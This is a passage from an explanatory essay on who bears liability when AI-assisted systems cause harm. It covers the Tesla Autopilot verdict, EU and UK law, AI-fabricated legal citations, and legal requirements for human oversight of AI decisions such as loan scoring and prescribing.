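Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share, about $86 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

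A jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because the jury is dividing damages. In this they differ from the measures of causal responsibility that researchers have proposed, which they otherwise resemble. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee and Tesla would each have a degree of responsibility of 1 if either could have prevented the crash alone.

In February 2026, trial judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. Florida's attorney general, supported by his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the verdict,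 according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

### Whether the car was defective

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge the product by the knowledge available when the company made it. The second test is close to a test of whether the designers were careful, so strict liability is less strict for designs than its name suggests.

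The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. One of their experts also suggested that a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

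In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car had all these features in 2019 and that none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. His foot was on the accelerator, so the car was responding to his input. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that are not there and so cause other crashes.

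This is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaint about roads. Tesla's own manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads. The car could apparently detect that Card Sound Road was neither, because it applied the lower speed limit there. Turning Autopilot off on such roads would seem to have required little new technology. So would a longer wait after a strikeout, since the car already counted strikeouts.

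The victims' side also had to show that these changes would have made a difference, which is harder. Drivers dropped phones and ran stop signs long before Autopilot existed, and other drivers have crashed at the same junction without it. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims' side, conceded that McGee might have been distracted anyway. But a longer wait might have forced him to steer for himself for the rest of the journey, giving him more reason to leave his phone on the floor. The jury could reasonably have inferred that he would have left it there, though nobody can be sure.

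The dispute over warnings depends on how one describes the danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that manufacturers need not warn people about obvious risks, and everyone knows that it is dangerous to look for a phone while speeding through a junction. It is less obvious that a car with automatic steering and emergency braking will not stop for a parked vehicle while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Tesla says that it gave extensive warnings and that McGee did not read them. The car did display an alert that its cruise control would not brake, but the alert appeared more than a minute before the crash.

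Tesla's marketing probably influenced the jury too. The judge's order describes a Tesla commercial that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, and he did not think Elon Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. Tesla argues that this material turned the trial into one about Musk.

### The $200 million

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for people's safety. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that because strict liability requires no fault, a jury that has heard only a strict-liability case may punish a company that was merely careless or even blameless. The group also argues that Tesla followed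 industry standards, tried to reduce misuse, and was less at fault than the driver. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in *Banner*, which Tesla says had nearly identical facts.

The jury received a separate instruction on gross negligence, so it did not have to infer recklessness from the defect. The 23 strikeouts could support its finding, because Tesla's system recorded McGee's misuse but did little to restrict him. It is much more doubtful that they show recklessness comparable to manslaughter, as Florida law requires. Tesla's smaller share of the fault does not settle the question, since both Tesla and McGee could have been reckless.

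The sides also disagree about how large the punitive award can be. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied this limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters say it applies only to the $42.57 million that Tesla owes. They rely on *Coates*, a 2023 case in which a jury found a tobacco company half responsible for a $300,000 loss, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. That precedent makes this argument one of Tesla's strongest.

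Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation in a case like this.

| Possible result on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The limit applies to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages may only equal compensation | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
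| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla is not liable | None | None | None |

One of Tesla's comparisons is misleading. Tesla says the punitive award is almost 10,000 times the federal civil penalty of $21,000 for a vehicle that breaks safety law. But the jury was punishing Tesla for a design it had sold to many drivers, and the award is about 1.9 times the $105 million maximum penalty for a related series of violations.

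### When the injured person was driving

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with McGee's share of the fault would collect nothing in most American states. In those states, if McGee had hit a tree, suffered $10 million in losses and sued Tesla, and a jury had divided responsibility the same way, he would have recovered nothing.

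| State's rule | Effect of the driver's own fault | He receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | Reduces his compensation by his percentage | $3.3 million |
| Modified comparative fault | Also bars his claim if his share is too large, usually above 50% or at 50% and above | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Any fault generally bars a negligence claim | Nothing in negligence |

Florida had the first rule at the time of the crash. In 2023 it adopted the second for most negligence and product claims, which bars people who are more than 50% at fault from recovering damages. A driver in McGee's position would get nothing from Tesla for a similar crash today, while a bystander could still recover Tesla's share.

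A small change in the jury's percentages can now decide whether an injured driver recovers almost half of his losses or nothing. In the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a person whose teammate was an AI system. Nobody has shown that jurors do the same with drivers, but if they did, a driver who would otherwise be 45% at fault could lose his whole claim.

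California still has the pure rule, so even a driver who was mostly at fault can have a claim worth settling. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a 2023 crash there in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, killing its driver and seriously injuring his brother. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla's marketing had led the driver to trust the system too much. The judge allowed the claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, calling the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", and Tesla settled on confidential terms in 2026. A claim like this attributes the driver's excessive trust partly to the manufacturer.

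### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

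A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must take account of a system's ability to keep learning after its release. While the product is under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Matthias worried that nobody would be to blame for what a learning system did after its release. Under strict liability, a victim can be compensated without a court deciding who was to blame.

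An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose an insulin pump with AI software gives a patient an overdose. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

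If the pump was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the technology is so complex that the patient would face excessive difficulty in proving her case even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or the causal link, once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the patient's records rule out an overdose. It can usually also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

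The directive would also have divided the Benavides loss differently. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to a victim does not fall because someone else contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly at fault. If a European court had found Tesla's car defective and valued the losses at $129 million, Tesla would have owed the victims the full sum and would have had to seek McGee's share from him under national law. However, the directive provides no punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for grief and pain.

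### Why the translator gains little

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property and lost data, but not for the defective product itself, property used only for work, or data used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

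Suppose the translator borrows €20,000 from another lender at 12% interest because the bank refused to lend to her at 8%. She pays about €800 more in the first year. The model contributed to this loss, but the loss is purely financial, so she has no claim under the directive and cannot use its rules on evidence. If the refusal had made her clinically depressed, the directive would cover that kind of harm, but she would still have to persuade a court that a mistaken credit score is a failure of safety.

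Suing in negligence would help her little more, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss and a bank does not normally owe strangers a duty to lend to them. She might have a claim under anti-discrimination law if the model had marked her down for her nationality, or under data protection law if the bank had misused her data. A model's supplier may also face such claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him, and in 2024 an American judge let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. But if the model merely misjudged an irregular income, the translator would probably bear the whole loss.

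In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped people in her position. It dealt with claims based on fault and could have applied to discrimination as well as injury. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, which include credit scoring under the EU AI Act. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

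The best argument for reviving the proposal is that the Product Liability Directive does not cover the harms that scoring systems are most likely to cause. A translator who suspects discrimination can seldom prove it without the bank's records. Opponents can reply that companies already face the AI Act, the new product rules and national law, and that another law would add cost and uncertainty. This is persuasive for injuries, which the product rules cover, but much less so for discriminatory refusals. However, the withdrawn proposal would still have required the translator to prove fault, and it would not have created a right to compensation for an honest misjudgement.

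### The person in the driving seat

McGee was legally the driver throughout, but under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some people in the driving seat will not legally be the driver. The Act allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely without a person monitoring them. While such a car is driving itself, the person who could take over is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators can fine the company responsible for it or withdraw the authorisation.

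The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The car can also require them to take over, and the immunity ends when they do so or when the time allowed runs out. Authorisation therefore depends partly on whether the car gives people enough time to respond. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in the Uber crash, could hardly meet that requirement.

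The Act mainly concerns criminal responsibility. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove a defect in the software. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

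None of this would have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to watch the road and an authorised self-driving system would not. Drivers therefore need to know which kind of car they have. The Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself, whereas the Florida jury heard about Tesla's marketing only after a fatal crash.

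### Lawyers and doctors

Professionals often still have a duty to check their work when a machine did most of it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer had used the chatbot for research, and the other had signed the brief without checking it. The judge said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He particularly criticized them for standing by the cases after others had questioned whether they existed.

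In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. But it declined to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the other side's lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either. No client has to prove a loss for a court to impose a sanction like this, because it penalizes the lawyer for failing in a duty to the court.

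Checking a citation takes a few minutes, but a doctor who disagrees with diagnostic software usually cannot look up who is right. Courts therefore have to decide whether following or rejecting the software's advice was reasonable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care instead gained no similar advantage.

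In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about half sided with the patient if AI software had also missed it, compared with nearly three-quarters if the software had found it. Telling jurors the software's error rates tended to help the radiologist. A hospital's lawyer would therefore want jurors to hear the software's false alarm rate, which is a fair argument if the radiologist had good reason to doubt the alarm in this case.

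These cases were hypothetical and lacked the expert witnesses and long deliberations of a real trial, but the results agree with the experiment by Leib and colleagues, in which people punished selfish choices less when the decision-maker had followed advice. A doctor who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to order another test whenever the software raises an alarm, even if he is confident it is wrong.

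### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss. The bank might buy its model from a supplier whose contract caps its liability at one year's fees, say €100,000. If the model discriminated and the bank had to pay applicants €1 million, the bank would bear €900,000 even if the supplier's carelessness had caused the whole problem. A bank in a stronger negotiating position might instead demand an indemnity, a promise that the supplier will reimburse it. Who bears the loss may therefore depend on bargaining power rather than on who could have found the fault.

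Such a contract does not bind the applicants, who never signed it. They can still sue the bank, and the contract settles only whether the bank gets its money back. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract, but only for losses that the directive covers.

Terms with customers raise a harder problem when software acts for the customer. If a customer lets an AI agent make payments, his bank could write terms that treat every payment by the agent as his own. That would encourage him to choose the agent carefully and limit its spending, but it would also make him pay for faults he could not have found, even though the bank might be able to spot an unusual payment before it went through. Consumer law may override terms that are unfair or that remove his rights over unauthorised payments, but it is not always clear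 whether a payment is unauthorised when he gave the agent permission to spend.

### Who has a reason to take care

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For invented citations, that is clearly the lawyer. For a self-driving car, it is more likely to be the manufacturer, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. Britain's immunity makes sense for that reason, as long as the car can drive safely without supervision. The Benavides crash is harder to judge, because McGee could have avoided it simply by leaving his phone on the floor, but Tesla could have made one software change that affected thousands of drivers like him.

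Several liability gives a manufacturer too little reason to make such a change. Suppose a change would cost Tesla $60 million and prevent one crash as harmful as this one, which caused losses of $129 million. The change is worth making, but if Tesla expects to pay only its 33% share of the losses, $42.57 million, it saves money by not making it. Joint and several liability would remove this problem, because the manufacturer would face the full loss whenever the driver could not pay.

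Punitive damages can also make up the difference. With them, Tesla would pay $242.57 million, almost twice the loss. The size of the award alone does not show that it would deter Tesla too much, because many crashes never lead to a judgment. The injured driver may have no claim, or the family may be unable to afford a long case. If Tesla paid this much after half of all crashes like this one and nothing after the rest, its average payment would be about $121 million, slightly less than the loss. Nobody knows the true proportion, however, and a Florida jury is supposed to punish bad conduct rather than make this calculation.

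The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears that manufacturers will respond by leaving out driver assistance altogether. This is a serious objection to very large awards, because a manufacturer pays for the crashes its system causes but receives no payment from the people whose lives the system saves. The objection is less convincing for this verdict, because Tesla could have reduced the danger by locking inattentive drivers out of Autopilot for longer while keeping it available to attentive ones.

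Liability law gives hardly anyone at the bank a reason to prevent refusals like the translator's. Suppose a default costs the bank €10,000 and a good loan earns it €1,000. The bank then already has a strong reason to avoid defaults. If it tried lending to ten of the unusual applicants the model would refuse, and six defaulted as expected, it would lose €56,000. It would be spending that money to find mistakes that cost it very little, since the creditworthy people it turns away can seldom sue.

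## Legal duties to keep a human overseer

Liability gives the bank little reason to avoid wrongful refusals, so rules about how it makes decisions may protect the translator better. In the EU, the AI Act requires human overseers for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) encourages organisations to keep a person involved by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone.

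### What the AI Act requires

A system can count as high-risk because of what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, a bank that buys a high-risk model and substantially modifies it also becomes its provider.

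Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
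- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

An officer who knows only that the model is right 87% of the time does not understand its limitations. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers accuracy for specific groups of people, but the supplier chooses which groups to examine. A supplier that compared accuracy only by sex and age would miss the problem with irregular incomes.

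The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them. For banks, complying with the governance rules in financial services law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

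Deployers must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a complaint, but often too short to tell whether the officer's approvals were sound, because many borrowers default later. Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the human oversight and how complaints will be handled, and the bank must send the results to the authorities.

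An officer whose overrides count against him at his annual review arguably lacks authority, and one who has thirty seconds for each file lacks support. But the Act does not say how much time an overseer needs. It also gives only the provider an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that deployers should share this duty, because they control many causes of the bias, such as workload and tiredness. This seems right, since the provider of a loan model cannot reduce the officer's workload.

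Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will display a notice and treat the duty as met. A provider eager to show that it had fought automation bias might go further and encourage overseers to doubt everything. If the officer then ignored the model, the extra mistakes would harm the bank and its applicants, while the provider could say that it had done its duty.

For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, the Act specifically requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly accepted one false match in ten, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 100. If the software's output led them to make the same errors, the second person would add little. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum,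 although a false match can be especially serious in these areas.

### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the loan model, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products, such as software in a medical device. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the American law firm Orrick, attributes the delay partly to difficulties with the technical standards that companies will use to show they comply.

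Orrick adds that stand-alone systems on the market before the new date will come under these rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore buy a model in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without taking on these duties. Rebuilding the model to treat unusual applicants better might bring it under the Act, which gives the bank a reason to leave a flawed model unchanged.

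### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

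The SCHUFA ruling limits an organisation's ability to escape the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process, which the word "solely" seems to allow. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which details it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

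In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself a decision under Article 22 if the score played a determining role in the granting of credit. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain a refusal properly. The agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice also left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

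If a supplier runs the loan model and sends the bank only a recommendation, and the bank's officer accepts every refusal, the case closely resembles SCHUFA's, and the supplier has made the decision. If the bank runs the model itself, no outside agency is involved, and the question is whether the officer's click keeps the decision from being solely automated. By the same reasoning, a click that never changes the result should not be enough.

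An officer who uses good judgement is a harder case. If he decides unusual files himself and follows the model on the rest, he overturns 22 of the 50 refusals the model recommends for unusual applicants, or 44%, and none of the other 450. The fairest conclusion is that he decides the unusual cases and the model decides the ordinary ones, although a court that looked only at the total might conclude that the model decides them all, because more than 95% of its 500 refusals stand. If the model decides only the ordinary cases, the bank would still need an exception for those, and it might struggle to show that automation was necessary for a contract when it employed someone who could decide instead.

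The translator's rights depend on which officer handled her case. If that officer accepted everything the system recommended, she could ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. If the bank also relied on the contract exception, she could insist that a person look at her contracts. These rights may help her more than a claim for damages, because they could lead to a new decision.

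A bank can comply with the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act concerns what providers and deployers put in place, whereas in the SCHUFA ruling the court examined the whole process of granting a loan. Training a loan officer and providing an override button may satisfy the AI Act, but if the credit score still determines the result, the bank has made an automated decision.

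Article 22 could change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal to move the article away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had dropped this change in a draft compromise. In October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that member states had agreed a position on the wider reform and would negotiate with the European Parliament.

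### What an overseer needs

Neither law defines effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | He can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | A manager routinely cancels his overrides |
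| Epistemic access | He knows enough about the situation, including what he can do and what would follow | He has not seen the figures for unusual applicants |
| Self-control | He can decide on any available course and carry it out | The work is so dull that he cannot keep his mind on it |
| Fitting intentions | He wants to reduce the risk | He wants only to clear the queue before lunch |

The power an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a working stop button, while someone who oversees software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice. Overseers do not need perfect knowledge, only enough to achieve their purpose.

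Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an overseer is effective exactly when he is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, a bank that denies its officer time, information or real authority can neither rely on him as a safeguard nor fairly blame him. The officer who clicked "refuse" because it was nearly lunchtime met the first three conditions but lacked fitting intentions, the fourth, so he was a poor overseer and could fairly be blamed. The officer with thirty seconds a file failed the second condition because he could not read the contracts.

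The definition's weak point is the word "enough". On ordinary files the officer is less accurate than the model, so he may understand his powers and want to do well, but still make decisions worse by using his own judgement. Arguably, he does not know enough to reduce the risk on those files, but nobody can tell whether he meets that condition without measuring his results. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight is failing than for certifying that it works.

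A bank can change an officer's authority more easily than his intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that a stimulating and satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. From their drone experiment, Faas and colleagues conclude that designers should give overseers knowledge and real influence when the aim is to prevent unethical outcomes, but that these matter less when the aim is only to improve performance.

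### Testing whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor would turn Article 14 into a checklist, with items such as whether a bank officer overseeing a model has been trained and can override it. At the other, an empirical test would measure whether the officer prevents harm under his normal working conditions. The checklist takes few resources, but a bank could pass it even if the officer never reads a file. The empirical test gives better evidence but requires expertise in running user studies.

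Suppose an inspector measures how many of the model's mistakes the officer catches. That number alone would be misleading.

| Officer | Model's 130 mistakes caught | Model's 870 correct recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 870 |
| Decides only the unusual files himself | 32 (25%) | 12 (1%) | 890 |
| Overrides whenever he disagrees | 104 (80%) | 174 (20%) | 800 |
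| Performs like the clinicians in the vignette study | 65 (50%) | 145 (17%) | 790 |

The officer who catches 80% of the model's mistakes does worse overall than the one who catches 25%, because he also reverses many good recommendations. An inspector therefore has to count both the mistakes an officer misses and the good recommendations he reverses, then compare the total with the number of mistakes the model would make alone.

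The inspector also needs to know the right answers. He could slip old files with known outcomes into the queue, but few of those will resemble the translator's file, because the bank has no outcomes for people it refused. He needs enough files too, because if he planted only ten mistakes, an officer who catches half of mistakes on average would catch eight or more about 5% of the time.

Laux and Ruschemeier show that people can disagree about the right answer even when the facts are clear. Suppose a provider defines a hiring system as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's standard, though inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably find the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied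 more on context than on such thresholds.

Proving automation bias after the event is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision what caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert witnesses are the most practical way to prove it. An expert could examine what the overseer had been told and check the recorded times of his decisions. If the bank's log showed that the officer confirmed 300 refusals in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, the expert could conclude without an experiment that he had not read the contracts.

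The evidence on oversight is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators spotted a machine's errors. They also cite a promising method that changes when a person is brought in. The machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, limiting the person's choice to this set has made the joint decisions more accurate.

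At the bank, the set would contain "approve", "refuse" or both, and the officer would decide whenever it contained both. But a guarantee that holds on average may not hold for the people who need it most. If the set contained the right answer for 98% of ordinary applicants but only 68% of unusual ones, it would still contain the right answer for 95% of all applicants. The bank would have to check the guarantee separately for each group, as it should have done for the model's accuracy.

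### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people often cannot perform the required oversight. The rules then legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to a human safeguard that does not work. The rules also shift the blame for failures from those who built or bought the system to whoever operates it.

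A bank manager who admitted that the model wrongly refuses 40% of creditworthy unusual applicants would have trouble justifying its use. The model might sound acceptable if he could add that an officer checks every refusal, even if the officer had no time to check anything. When the translator complained, the officer's name would be on the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues add that such a moral crumple zone can keep a faulty system in use. Sterz and colleagues also point out the irony that organisations often introduce AI to overcome the failings of human experts, and then ask those same experts to supervise it.

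Green proposes that institutions show that people can oversee a system before relying on human oversight. The proposal is strong because it would put the burden of proof on the institution. A bank could meet that burden if its officer raised the number of correct decisions from 870 to 890, but not if the officer lowered it to 790. The requirement would also reveal when a model is unacceptable without an overseer and no better with one.

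The AI Act partly addresses the criticism that human oversight excuses bad systems. Under Article 14, oversight is a protection against risks that remain "despite the application of other requirements", so a provider cannot lawfully rely on a loan officer's oversight instead of making the system accurate and testing it. But the Act does not require the bank to show beforehand that its officer improves decisions. Green's criticism therefore applies less to the law's purpose than to what a bank can do without being penalized.

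The Act has a further gap for systems that only support human work. Some systems are exempt from the high-risk rules if they check a completed human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Suppose a teacher marks an exam and software then suggests that the mark is too high. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may still lead the teacher to change a correct mark. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and the exemption removes the duty to address automation bias.

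### Why keep a person

None of this shows that people should leave the decision entirely to machines. The simplest reason to keep a person is that some people, like the loan officer, judge unusual cases better than the model does. But if engineers raised the model's accuracy on unusual applicants to 90%, the same argument would be a reason to remove him.

A right to contest a refusal is useful whether the model or the officer is more accurate. The translator may know something that neither of them considered, such as a new contract that starts next month, and an appeal lets her tell someone who can change the result. She could appeal even if a machine made the first decision. If 100 of the 500 refused applicants appealed and the officer spent his 40 hours on nothing else, he would have 24 minutes for each appeal. But people must know they can appeal and be willing to do it, and the most vulnerable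 applicants may be the least likely to try.

Others appeal to dignity. SCHUFA's method assumes that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics, and it may seem disrespectful to decide someone's application without considering her as an individual. But an experienced officer also generalises from past borrowers, so the objection must be that nobody was prepared to listen to her or give her reasons. That is a serious complaint, but adding an officer who confirms her refusal without opening the file would not show her any more respect.

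These reasons justify having a person decide unusual cases and hear appeals much more than they justify having a person confirm every decision. If a bank made its officer confirm every decision to satisfy a regulator, he might have no time for unusual cases and appeals.

### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah has tried reducing physician oversight of an AI system as experience accumulates. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

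Suppose the system prescribes a cream to a patient who has reported an allergy to one of its ingredients. Who should be held responsible for the mistake depends on the stage.

| Stage | What the physician can do | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Stop the prescription before the patient receives it | The physician, if a careful doctor would have noticed the allergy, and the company for the system's error |
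| Up to the 500th | Correct it, perhaps after the patient has used the cream | The company for the original prescription, and the physician for harm that a careful review would have prevented |
| Weekly samples | Correct the sampled cases and look for patterns | The company for most errors, and the physician only for careless checks of the sample |

A court might divide liability differently from the table, which is based on each party's power and knowledge. The important change comes with the 101st patient, when the system starts to act before any physician has looked at the case. After that, a careful review can limit the harm to a patient but may come too late to prevent it. The state should also have to explain, at every stage, why it thought reducing oversight was safe.

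The early stages can reveal frequent mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the system prescribed wrongly for one patient in 200, there would be only a 39% chance that the first 100 prescriptions included a mistake. If physicians caught half of such mistakes, as the clinicians in the vignette study did, they would have a 22% chance of catching at least one by the 100th patient and a 71% chance by the 500th. Finding no mistakes in the first 100 patients is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe, though the short list of creams limits the harm a mistake can do.

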